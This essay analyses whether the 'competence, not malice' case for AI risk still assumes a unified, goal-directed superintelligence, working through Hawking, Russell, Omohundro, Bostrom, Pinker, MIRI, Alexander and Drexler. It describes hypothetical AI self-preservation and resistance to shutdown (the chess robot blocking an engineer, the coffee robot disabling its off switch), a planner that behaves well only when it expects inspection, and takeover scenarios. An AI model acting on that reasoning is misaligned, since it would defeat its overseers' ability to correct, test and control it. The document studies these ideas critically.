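# Does the "competence, not malice" case for AI risk still assume a unified goal-directed superintelligence?

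## The "competence, not malice" argument and its assumptions

The "competence, not malice" argument is that a very capable AI system could do enormous harm without hating anybody, because it would be pursuing a goal that its designers specified badly. People who work on AI safety use it to correct the popular picture of the killer robot. Critics reply that the argument still assumes a single superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that directs all its abilities toward one stable goal, which they consider just as speculative as the killer robot. Judging this criticism requires knowing which assumptions the argument depends on, and the short public versions leave many of them out.

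### Hawking's answer and Russell's argument

The best-known version of the argument is the physicist Stephen Hawking's. In October 2015 he answered questions from the public on Reddit, and the physicist Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. One questioner taught AI to classes that always ended up having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher argued that software has no motives or evil intent and merely optimises a function that people wrote, and that the real danger is the same as with any complex and half-understood code, which may misbehave in cases nobody foresaw. Hawking replied "You're right", and added, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. He compared humanity to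 ants. Somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project need not hate ants to drown them by flooding a region that contains an anthill. An extract from his last writings in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) repeats the passage almost word for word.

Hawking and the teacher agreed less than the friendly tone suggests. The teacher worried about any program that its makers do not fully understand, however stupid the program is, while Hawking's answer was about a superintelligence with goals. When a biologist then asked why a machine that never evolved would compete with people for resources, Hawking conceded that a designed system could have any drives. But he added that an extremely intelligent one would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, as a step towards whatever goal it had. He therefore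 still relied on a drive to survive, but derived it from the system's goals instead of treating it as an instinct.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had set out the reasoning more fully a year earlier. Edge.org had published *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier likened belief in a coming superintelligence to superstition about a deity that runs the world. In the discussion that accompanied it, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker both doubted that greater intelligence would bring any motive to harm people. Russell (2014) replied to the sceptics in *Of myths and moonshine*. The core of his reply, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, is that the concern is an AI's ability to make high-quality decisions, not consciousness. Quality here means the expected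 utility of the results, according to a utility function the designers supply. Russell sees two problems with this. The function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to gain physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

Russell then observed that if a system optimises a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. One of those others may be something that people care about. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

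### Agents and expected utility

Russell's vocabulary comes from decision theory. An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a system that chooses actions by their expected effects on the world, in order to bring about some outcome. A utility function attaches a number to every outcome, higher for the outcomes the agent ranks higher. An expected-utility maximiser takes each available action a, multiplies the utility U(o) of every possible outcome o by the probability P(o|a) of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

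EU(a) = Σₒ P(o|a) · U(o)

It then picks the action with the largest sum. The formula has no term for feelings and does not restrict what U may reward.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, reached the conclusion that Hawking and Russell later relied on. His example is a chess-playing robot, and in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) he gives it a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and an engineer tries to unplug it. If it does nothing, it wins no more games, so the expected utility is 0. If it tries to block the engineer, with a one in ten chance of success, the expected utility is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The utility function doesn't count harm to the engineer, so the robot chooses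 to block. To reverse that choice, the designers would have to add a penalty larger than 100 for resisting.

Omohundro derives several other tendencies in the same way. More computing power and more money for chess tutors would help the robot win more games, so it has reason to acquire them. It also has reason to resist a programmer who wants it to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. He calls these tendencies drives and defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so they are defaults that careful design could remove. Russell's example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

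Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from a research group at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the program's search space. That seems right about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which chose only among legal chess moves, none of which could protect its power cable. Omohundro's robot differs because it ranks states of the world, which include plugs and engineers. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal. He claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would converge on this pattern, whatever techniques its builders used. He based the claim partly on theorems about coherent choice, according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences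 can lose resources and gain nothing in return.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into two theses. The first, orthogonality, holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether a fully rational or fully moral being could have such goals. The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not establish how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Nor does it show that the systems people build will have bad goals.

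Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive improvement, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel, and notes that most adults file tax returns though nobody would say they have a drive to do so. He also qualifies the thesis in ways that popular versions omit. The argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. Agents that can't gather resources easily may find that getting more isn't worth the effort, and powerful rivals complicate matters in ways that he says nobody yet fully understands.

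The paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom described in 2003 in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, combines the two theses. It is a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In his account, well-meaning programmers cause this by making a big mistake when they design the goal. Orthogonality allows a superintelligence to have such a goal, and instrumental convergence explains why an innocent-sounding goal would lead it to take everything. Bostrom did not offer this as a forecast, and the Alignment Forum's entry *Paperclip maximizer* explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a system and because the goal carries little emotional weight. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these ideas to a wide public,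 repeats the conclusion for machines that calculate the decimals of pi or count grains of sand.

### Why the unlisted variable goes to zero

Russell's point about variables can be tested with small numbers in an ordinary setting. A planner has 100 units of money to divide between a factory's output (x) and a filter that keeps waste out of a river (s), so x + s = 100. The filter works only with 20 units or more, and the designers intend to spend 80 on output and 20 on the filter. But the objective they write down is U = x. Their intended plan scores 80, while spending everything on output scores 100. Each unit moved from the filter to output adds a point, so the optimum gives the filter nothing.

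The objective does not mention the filter, which loses resources only because it shares a budget with something the objective counts. If the filter had a separate budget, every value of s would score the same and the planner would have no reason to change s. The "often" in Russell's sentence therefore matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, another Alignment Forum piece, adds a related qualification that the claim is most likely to hold where the system pushes its counted variables to unusual values, and may fail where they need only reach plausible ones. A planner whose objective is satisfied by 60 units of output has 40 left over, and the objective gives it no reason to keep them from the filter. But when a pure maximiser works with a shared budget, the result is not an accident of sloppy wording. *Edge instantiation* describes a systematic tendency for the highest-scoring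 solution to lie at an extreme edge of the options, as when a system maximises the number of smiling faces by making each one as tiny as possible.

A weak search may never reach that edge. Suppose the planner cannot solve the problem outright, so it draws n plans at random, with every split equally likely, and keeps the one that scores highest. On average, that plan allocates 100n/(n+1) units to output and leaves 100/(n+1) for the filter.

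| Plans drawn | Average units for output | Average units left for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 |

The planner with four draws does on average what the designers wanted, even though its objective ignores half of what they wanted. Stopping a search early has a similar effect. A planner that starts from an even split and moves one unit at a time towards higher scores reaches 100 and 0 after fifty steps, but if somebody stops it after twenty, the split is 70 and 30 and the filter still works. The objective is equally bad in all these cases and only the thoroughness of the search differs, so competence is the danger in the sense that a more thorough search produces a worse result.

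The designers could protect the filter by forbidding every plan that gives it less than 20 units, but they would have to think of the filter first, and Russell worries that nobody can list everything of value in advance. The planner is only a few lines of arithmetic and would do nothing to stop a person from resetting the split by hand. The example therefore supports what Russell wrote about imperfect objectives but doesn't test his claim about self-preservation.

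### The five assumptions

The argument relies on five assumptions to get from a misspecified goal to the defeat of humanity: the system acts as a unit, its goal is stable across situations, it pursues the goal without limits on time or scope, it is competent enough to overcome opposition, and the goal conflicts with human interests. A system can meet some of these assumptions without meeting the others.

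The assumption of unity is easy to miss because the word "system" implies it. Bostrom made it explicit in 2003. His definition of superintelligence allows for a network of computers, but he excludes corporations and the scientific community because they are "not sufficiently integrated to count as 'intellects'". The assumption is therefore about integration, not the number of machines. Omohundro expects his systems to make copies of themselves that promote the same utility function. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that, for programs that swap memories and duplicate themselves, it may make more sense to count agents by their final values than by their bodies. Many systems with different tasks could also cause harm together, but nobody could predict that harm by asking what a single goal requires.

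An agent has a reason to keep its current goal because it judges its options by that goal. If it wants X, turning itself into something that wants Y makes X less likely, so it will not do that. Bostrom used this reasoning in 2003 to argue that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, which shows that the assumption does not by itself favour disaster. He applied it only to a superintelligence with a definite goal structure and an identifiable top goal. It need not apply to people, who have competing drives that change with their state and may have no top goal at all. By 2012 he had added exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Even without these exceptions, the argument explains why an agent would protect a goal it already has, but does not establish whether a given system has one goal that carries over from one situation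 to the next.

The paperclip maximiser has an open-ended goal, while the coffee robot does not. The robot's errand takes ten minutes, after which it has no reason to guard its switch, but "as many paperclips as possible" has no end. Bostrom argues in a footnote that even a limited goal may not limit an agent's use of resources. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to verify that it had made 32. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure of success and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check then raises the probability of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. If success is worth 1, checks carry no penalty and no other action offers more, a maximiser never stops. If each check reduces utility by 0.001, it stops after the first. The result therefore depends on whether the utility function penalises effort, which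 Bostrom acknowledges by describing an agent with no relevant penalty. The same is true of the planner whose objective is satisfied by 60 units of output. If its objective were to be certain of reaching that target, it could use the other 40 units of its budget as a reserve, and the filter would be at risk again.

The argument ends in catastrophe only if the system is overwhelmingly competent, because someone would stop a mediocre system with the paperclip goal before it did much harm. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be unrivalled and able to thwart any attempt to block its top goal. His 2012 claim about unlimited resource acquisition is likewise about a "singleton", a superintelligence that faces no significant rivals or opposition. A real case of harm without malice occurred in 2012, when defective code in the trading algorithms of the firm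 Knight Capital made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and lost $440 million before tax. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, uses the episode to argue against the idea that only a malevolent machine is dangerous. The episode supports that point, but it is not evidence that a system could hold out against people who want to turn it off.

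The last assumption, a conflict with human interests, depends partly on the others. A desktop computer calculating the decimals of pi harms nobody. The calculation becomes a threat when it has no end, so that more matter always means more decimals, and when the system is strong enough to take the matter. Conflict can also stay hidden. Bostrom describes an agent that cooperates with people as long as this yields the most decimals, then turns on them once it expects to calculate more without them.

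Removing malice changes only the last of the five assumptions, the conflict between the machine and its makers. The revised story attributes that conflict to a misspecified goal, helped by instrumental convergence, instead of the killer robot's hatred. Unity, the stable goal, open-ended scope and overwhelming competence remain unchanged, since none of them depended on what the machine felt. MIRI's shorter list of what Bostrom's argument assumes includes neither consciousness nor ill will. It consists of buggy code with real-world consequences, the possibility of a generalised Deep Blue, and a mismatch between the intended and actual code that would not disable the machine. But Deep Blue was one machine with one fixed objective, and MIRI generalises it by extending its expertise from chess positions to arbitrary arrangements of the physical world. The second item therefore already includes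 unity, a stable goal and most of the open-ended scope.

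## Brooks and Pinker: intelligence does not supply motives

Rodney Brooks and Steven Pinker argue that making a machine more intelligent does not give it a wish to harm anyone. People who work on AI safety largely agree, and reply that their argument never relied on such a wish. But Brooks and Pinker also doubt that a machine would pursue one overriding goal of any kind, and this reply does not address that doubt.

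### Brooks on machines without intent

Brooks, a robotics entrepreneur, answered a run of alarmed press articles with a short essay, Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (November 2014). He thinks it is a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years, and he compares the fear to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer decides that it can't trust people and starts murdering them. He does not discuss a machine that does harm by pursuing a badly specified goal.

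Brooks thought the alarmed commentators had mistaken progress in one part of AI for progress towards a being with a will of its own. Deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on examples, had taught machines to recognise cats in pictures and to tell when a rising temperature in a jet engine meant that something was about to fail. Brooks wrote that such a machine does not know what a cat is, or that cats and dogs resemble each other more than either resembles a salamander. He added that deep learning does not help to give a machine intentions, wants or "overarching goals". He argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions, a deep understanding of people in order to outwit them, and hands or other tools good enough to outmanoeuvre them. He thought this would probably take centuries, and that the next thirty years would, with spectacular luck, bring AI with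 "the intentionality of a lizard".

Brooks's main example is the Roomba, which he thought perhaps had more volition than any other robot of its day. It comes out on schedule, gets around furniture that somebody has moved, and avoids falling down stairs. When its sensor detects the sound of dirt in the suction system, it circles the spot until the noise drops below a threshold. But it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle, and it does not know that houses exist or that it cleans them for somebody.

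The Roomba is goal-directed in a modest sense, since it keeps steering toward a clean floor when the furniture changes. Its objective is slightly misspecified because it responds to noise rather than dirt, so a pebble stuck in the suction system might keep it circling on a clean floor. That would be a nuisance at most, since anybody can pick the robot up. Brooks was right that the robots of 2014 could not conquer anyone, but such a limited machine is poor evidence about what a capable one would do with a faulty objective.

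Brooks supported his estimate of centuries with the history of flight. Winged aircraft had existed for more than a hundred years before researchers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and that took new mathematics as well as faster computers. He also cited a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found no difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. In a blog comment that MIRI quotes, Sotala pointed out that Brooks had immediately gone on to make a very confident prediction of his own. If nobody knows, his estimate of centuries is also a guess. Deep learning has since produced language models that can generate detailed explanations of how a cat differs from a salamander, so much of what Brooks wrote about knowledge is out of date. He could still be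 right about goals, because a system can produce such explanations without having any plan for the world.

### MIRI's reply

MIRI replied in 2015 that Brooks had missed the argument. It said he had confused worries about future general AI with worries about the narrow systems of the day, and had assumed that anyone who called the problem urgent must think general AI was close. Bostrom, whose book had set off the debate, was less sure than many researchers that it was close. A 2013 survey asked the most cited authors in AI when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070, and Bostrom thought these left too little room for later dates. MIRI wanted work to start early because reliable general AI may be much harder to build than general AI. If general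 AI were 200 years away but a safe version were 250 years away, the long wait would be little comfort.

MIRI's other complaint concerns malice. It took Brooks to be imagining an AI that becomes more human-like as it becomes more intelligent, until it acquires pride, resentment or greed and rebels. MIRI described a different course of events, in which an AI gets steadily better at building and testing predictive models and at planning, which means coming up with sequences of actions and promoting those that rank higher in a preference ordering. Developers have economic reasons to make these abilities more powerful and general, and to have the AI improve its own design. Such an AI would probably end up treating people as resources or as competition simply by continuing to output the actions its planning algorithm promotes.

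The scenario includes no emotions and does not depend on consciousness, so Brooks's objection to malevolence does not apply to it. But it does include a preference ordering, a ranking that determines which of two sequences of actions the machine will favour. If one ranking covers everything the machine might do, and survives while the machine redesigns itself, it amounts to what Brooks called an overarching goal. MIRI says readers can avoid words such as "goals" and "beliefs" when discussing a machine like Deep Blue, because the terminology is inessential. The scenario still depends on the ranking, whatever it is called, and critics of the revised story doubt that a capable AI would have one.

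MIRI does explain why somebody might build such a machine. Planning is useful, so computer scientists are likely to develop it even if they never develop a sentient or emotional AI. This forecast of what people will want may well be right about planning, but it is less convincing about how much the machine's ranking will cover. A delivery company needs a planner that ranks routes and schedules, and that ranking does not cover what to do with the rest of the planet. MIRI expects the ranking to cover more as the machine becomes more capable, and most of the disagreement is about that step. MIRI also wrote that nobody was asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots" could take over the world, but a decade later the argument was largely about systems that grew out of chatbots.

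### Pinker's case against the misspecified goal

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker considers two threats imaginary. The first is the old fear that computers will enslave people in a quest for domination. The second is the misspecified-goal threat, a "newer version" in which computers subjugate people by accident because they single-mindedly pursue some goal and ignore the side effects.

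Pinker answers the old fear with the ideas of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who explained purpose in terms of feedback and control. In Wiener's account, a system has a purpose when it acts to reduce the difference between its current state and a goal state, as a thermostat does with temperature. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker writes. The two occur together in people because natural selection is competitive and gave human brains goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. He sees no law that would make every intelligent system acquire those goals.

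This premise is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker finds it reassuring because intelligence alone gives a machine no motive to rule, while Bostrom treats it as a warning because intelligence alone gives it no motive to spare anyone either. The premise alone supports neither the reassurance nor the warning. In a note on an earlier version of Pinker's argument, MIRI agrees with him that intelligence and final goals are separate, but replies that machines with unrelated final goals may still share intermediate ones, without any desire to dominate.

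MIRI also compares AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. This comparison helps its case less. An invasive species is good at seizing resources because its ancestors had to compete for them, which is also how Pinker explains human ambition. MIRI says that an AI's decision criteria need not resemble those of animals, and offers the comparison mainly to discourage people from imagining a human-like machine. The case for shared intermediate goals must therefore rest on the reasoning about expected utility, which applies only to a system that already ranks outcomes in the world.

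Pinker also denies that intelligence is a single power that a machine could have in unlimited amounts. He calls it "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains. For example, people can find food and bring up children, and computers can simulate the climate. He argues that a faster processor would not make a real system omniscient, because it would still have to learn about the world one domain at a time, at the speed at which events unfold. Even a machine that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people helped it build processors and robots and gave it control of much of the engineered world.

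These points are arguments against overwhelming competence and, indirectly, against unity. The gadgets are weaker evidence against unity than they first appear, because on Pinker's account a human mind is also a contraption of gadgets, and people can still spend years on one project. The brain in a vat stays harmless only if people leave it there. Knight Capital's trading code did its damage without robots because the firm had connected it to the market. Pinker also supported his case by saying that the AI of 2019 could handle only narrow problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, a description that language models have since made obsolete.

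### Whether intelligence includes balancing goals

Pinker then retells the standard examples of the newer fear. An AI that has to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. An AI with the goal of making people happy puts everybody on a dopamine drip, or, if it learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces, covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains yet causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argues that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an add-on that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of interpreting what a speaker means in context.

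This is hard to reconcile with what Pinker says about motives. If goals come from outside intelligence, more intelligence cannot supply a goal that the designers left out. He could avoid the contradiction by saying that intelligence balances whatever goals a system already has. But that would not help the town below the dam unless somebody had given the machine the goal of keeping the town dry.

The planner that divides a budget between a factory and a river filter illustrates this. If output is its only objective, it has no competing goals to balance. Suppose the designers add a bonus for giving the filter the 20 units it needs. With a bonus of 30, the plan with a working filter scores 80 + 30 = 110 points, which beats the 100 points for output alone. With a bonus of 10, it scores only 90, and the planner chooses output over the river. A more intelligent planner would find the winning plan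 faster, but which plan wins depends on the size of the bonus, which the designers chose.

In the same example, a system with several goals can still be a maximiser. Output plus a bonus for the filter is still one utility function, and a planner can pursue it as relentlessly as it pursued output alone. The critics' charge depends on whether a system gives its goals the same fixed weights in every situation. People seem not to, since they weigh money against leisure differently when they are tired or in company. Pinker's remark about conflicting goals would be a stronger objection if he had argued that capable machines will be similarly inconsistent, but he says only that they will be good at balancing goals.

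Pinker's more practical argument is that engineers design technology to satisfy multiple conditions. Someone building a dam controller will already be thinking about floods, and is unlikely to give it a single number to maximise. If people build AI this way, the paperclip maximiser is a poor guide to real systems, even though the concept of intelligence doesn't rule it out. The remaining danger would come from conditions nobody thought to include, which is what worried Russell.

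### Understanding an intention and adopting it

Pinker argues that a machine able to outwit humanity would surely understand that a request for paperclips is not a request to destroy the world. The usual reply is that this is true, but a machine can know what its designers meant and still have no reason to do it.

In the expected-utility formula, the probabilities, P(o|a), represent an agent's understanding, and the utilities, U(o), represent its goal. Better understanding makes the probabilities more accurate but does not change the utilities. Suppose the factory planner, whose only objective is output, learns that its designers wanted a clean river. It can now predict that they will be dismayed if the filter fails, but their dismay does not reduce its utility.

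The knowledge starts to matter if the designers might intervene. Suppose there is a probability p that they notice the broken filter and close the factory, reducing output to zero. Spending everything on output then has an expected value of 100 × (1 − p), while keeping the filter working yields a certain 80. The planner protects the river if p is greater than 0.2 and ruins it if p is smaller. It understands the designers perfectly in both cases, but behaves well only when they are likely enough to intervene. Pinker is therefore mistaken to claim that the scenario requires a machine too stupid to grasp a request.

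Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, illustrates the distinction with human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave many surviving descendants. Many people understand this, but very few make it their goal to have as many children as possible.

The example shows that a creature can understand what it was selected for without adopting it as a goal, but it doesn't show how often something similar would happen in a machine. Developers, unlike evolution, can state their intentions and train a system on examples of people carrying out such requests properly. A system trained this way might learn to aim for what the speaker intends, and its skill at interpreting language would then make it safer. The example also fits badly with the idea of a unified optimiser, because selection by a single criterion produced creatures with many competing drives and no obvious top goal. If training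 a machine has a similar result, the machine may not pursue the goals its developers intended, but it may also not pursue any single goal consistently.

### Testing and the culture of safety

Pinker also argues that people who predict disaster write as if advanced societies had never become obsessed with safety. Deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99 per cent, since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics and introducing countless regulations, devices and design changes. He expects them to treat AI the same way, developing it in small steps, testing it before use and constantly adjusting it.

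This is his strongest argument, and it does not depend on any theory of intelligence. But Knight Capital had programmers who could automate its trading and still released defective code, so skill and carelessness can coexist in one firm. Also, accident statistics improved cars because each crash was small and left plenty of people to learn from it, but nobody could learn from an accident that ended humanity.

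Whether testing would catch a misspecified goal in time depends on how quickly the system improves and whether it can anticipate the test. The factory planner looks harmless when it compares only a few random plans but ruins the river when it compares many, so a company that tested the weak version and then released the strong one would miss the problem. If the company increased the number of plans gradually, it would see the filter's share shrink and could correct the objective before increasing the number again. Gradual development therefore supports Pinker's argument, provided the planner behaves similarly under test and in use. The planner that protects the river only when it expects an inspection would pass every trial, but it would need a model of its inspectors and an objective that stays the same inside and outside the test. The advocates' answer to Pinker on testing therefore assumes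 more of the features of a unified agent than their answer on malice does.

### From GPT-3 to the open letters

Language models soon tested Pinker's view of intelligence. In June 2022 he joined an email debate about OpenAI's model GPT-3 and whether larger models of the same kind could eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced part of the exchange in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022). By Aaronson's account, he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by the model's abilities, while Pinker and the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were more impressed by its blunders.

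The exchange led Pinker to explain why he accepts IQ for people but not for machines, in a passage that Richard Hanania reprints in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* (2023). Psychologists speak of general intelligence, or g, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Pinker defends g as a measure of differences among people but considers it irrelevant to AI because it explains almost nothing about how thinking works. He compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems too, but nobody can design an engine from the rating, and he considers a supervehicle with an enormous score a mere fantasy. In his emails to Hanania, he adds that believers in superintelligence treat IQ as a "magic potion" and, as far as he can recall, never mention the research on it.

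Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* on the Alignment Forum had a different complaint. One of them, who loves Pinker's books, was sad to see him debate AI for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another took his phrase "alpha-male lust for domination" as a sign that he had not understood the other side. Their complaint is fair, although they overlook his 2019 discussion of misspecified goals. Even there, Pinker never considers that a harmless-sounding goal might give a machine a reason to resist being switched off.

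Pinker later broadened his criticism. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as calling discussions of the threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI, among other subjects. He writes that participants start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. He has a point, because the probabilities multiply. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent. At 50 per cent a step, it is 3 per cent. But this is the probability of one particular story, and AI could cause a catastrophe by a route that skips some of the steps.

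In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and explained why in an open letter in *Quillette*. Alexander (2026) replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with an open letter that quotes Pinker's argument that advocates treat intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through people to an omniscient machine. Pinker repeats that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

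Alexander answers that his case needs no philosophical claim beyond the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He reminds Pinker that they disagreed earlier about GPT-2 and GPT-3, which failed at problems as simple as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted in 2022 that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander also cites the kind of research on intelligence that Pinker had found missing. Psychologists have found something like g, the general factor of intelligence, in rats, and others have found similar patterns in primates and birds. For AI, he cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which, as he reports it, a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on any benchmark.

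Pinker could fairly respond that the common factor resembles his car rating. Developers who spend more on a model tend to improve everything about it, so the scores would rise together even if separate mechanisms produced them. But if abilities have risen together with each generation, it is reasonable to expect the next generation to be better at most things, whatever the mechanism. Alexander illustrates this with a spoof paper from 2017, which argues that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person. He concedes that present systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but expects them to keep improving until they surpass people even at the tasks they now do worst.

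He gives strong evidence about competence but little about goals. A model can be better at translation, sonnets and political forecasting without having a goal that connects them. He does mention that models with higher general scores are also better at agency, executive function and work over long periods, which brings the evidence closer to the disputed assumptions. But a system that works well for a long time on whatever task it receives may still have no goal that lasts from one task to the next.

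The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying a report by The Decoder on 29 September 2026, writes that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable large language models would become and did not expect AI companies to be so reckless in releasing their products. The second admission weakens his 2019 essay more than the first, because he had called the misspecified-goal scenarios self-refuting partly on the grounds that no competent designer would release an untested machine.

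He still rejects the paperclip maximiser because he thinks it confuses intelligence with a desire for dominance. This repeats his old mistake, since the paperclip machine has no such desire. IT之家's explanatory note contains a better objection, that the scenario presupposes an AI that fanatically pursues only one goal.

Pinker does worry about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that lack constraints. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 20 per cent, and wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow development. Pinker can worry about unconstrained agents and dismiss the paperclip maximiser without contradicting himself, because an agent with access to a company's computers could do serious damage in an afternoon while carrying out one badly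 specified task, without having a lasting goal or the ability to defeat humanity.

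## Drexler: advanced AI as bounded services

Eric Drexler expects far more of machines than Pinker does, but he too doubts that they will have a single lasting goal. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed his account of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked. He thinks AI can surpass people at nearly every task, including the design of better AI, without anyone having to build a superintelligent agent.

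### The rational agent as an idealised human

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to the expected-utility maximiser itself. Theorists first developed it as an idealised model of human decision makers, and writers on AI then applied it to machines. In a talk of the same title, Drexler (2018) explained that they did so because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so people started from the intelligent systems they did know, human beings. They abstracted away human values and cognitive limits but kept the idea of a mind that guides decisions, leaving what Drexler calls a "mind-shaped slot".

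Bostrom warned against picturing a superintelligence as human-like, because human minds form a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler replies that minds of every kind form a tiny cluster in a larger space of intelligent systems. He thinks writers on AI often carry over assumptions from biology without noticing, imagining an individual that exists continuously, learns from its own experience, improves by modifying itself and pursues goals in the world. Engineers, by contrast, can assemble a system from components, train it on pooled data, start copies on demand and give each a specific task.

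This is a more precise version of the charge that AI safety advocates stopped assuming malice but still imagine AI as a unified, goal-directed agent. But the human origin of that model doesn't show that it fits machines badly, and Omohundro's argument that powerful AI would converge on this pattern doesn't depend on that origin. Drexler accepts that people have argued persuasively for some tendency toward it, but disputes how large a share of possible capable systems the tendency affects.

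He also thinks the mathematics of rational choice implies less about a system's goals than it seems to. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. A system violates those conditions only if no utility function could describe its choices, so even a system that never acts, or acts only once, satisfies them. We therefore can't tell from a system's consistency whether its goals concern the next ten seconds or the next ten thousand years.

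### How a collection of services becomes general

Drexler begins by describing AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks for somebody. He calls these tasks services, and a typical service delivers a bounded result using bounded time and resources.

Research and development also consists of tasks, such as designing training algorithms, testing systems and laying out chips, so if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too. By 2017 researchers were already using machine learning to find better designs for neural networks, though people still had to define the range of designs the programs searched. In his talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that another laborious task, choosing the hyperparameters that govern a training run, would need human judgement. A DeepMind paper then showed a program outperforming people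 at it.

As developers automate more of this work, each generation of tools helps them produce the next, and progress accelerates. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and later writers usually pictured one machine rewriting itself. In Drexler's version, no machine has to rewrite itself, because some programs propose designs, others train or test them, and the result is a separate product. He thinks a self-improving agent would be harder to build, since engineers would have to combine all these functions in one system and make it act independently, and that it would perform no better.

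Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A single person has this ability, but in his model it belongs to a collection of AI services. When someone asks for a service that doesn't exist yet, development services create it. The collection is therefore general even if no single system in it is. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

The argument shows that AI could speed up its own development without a self-improving agent, but not that developers will prefer to work this way. To argue that they will, Drexler relies on his claim that integration adds difficulty and no value, which became his critics' main target.

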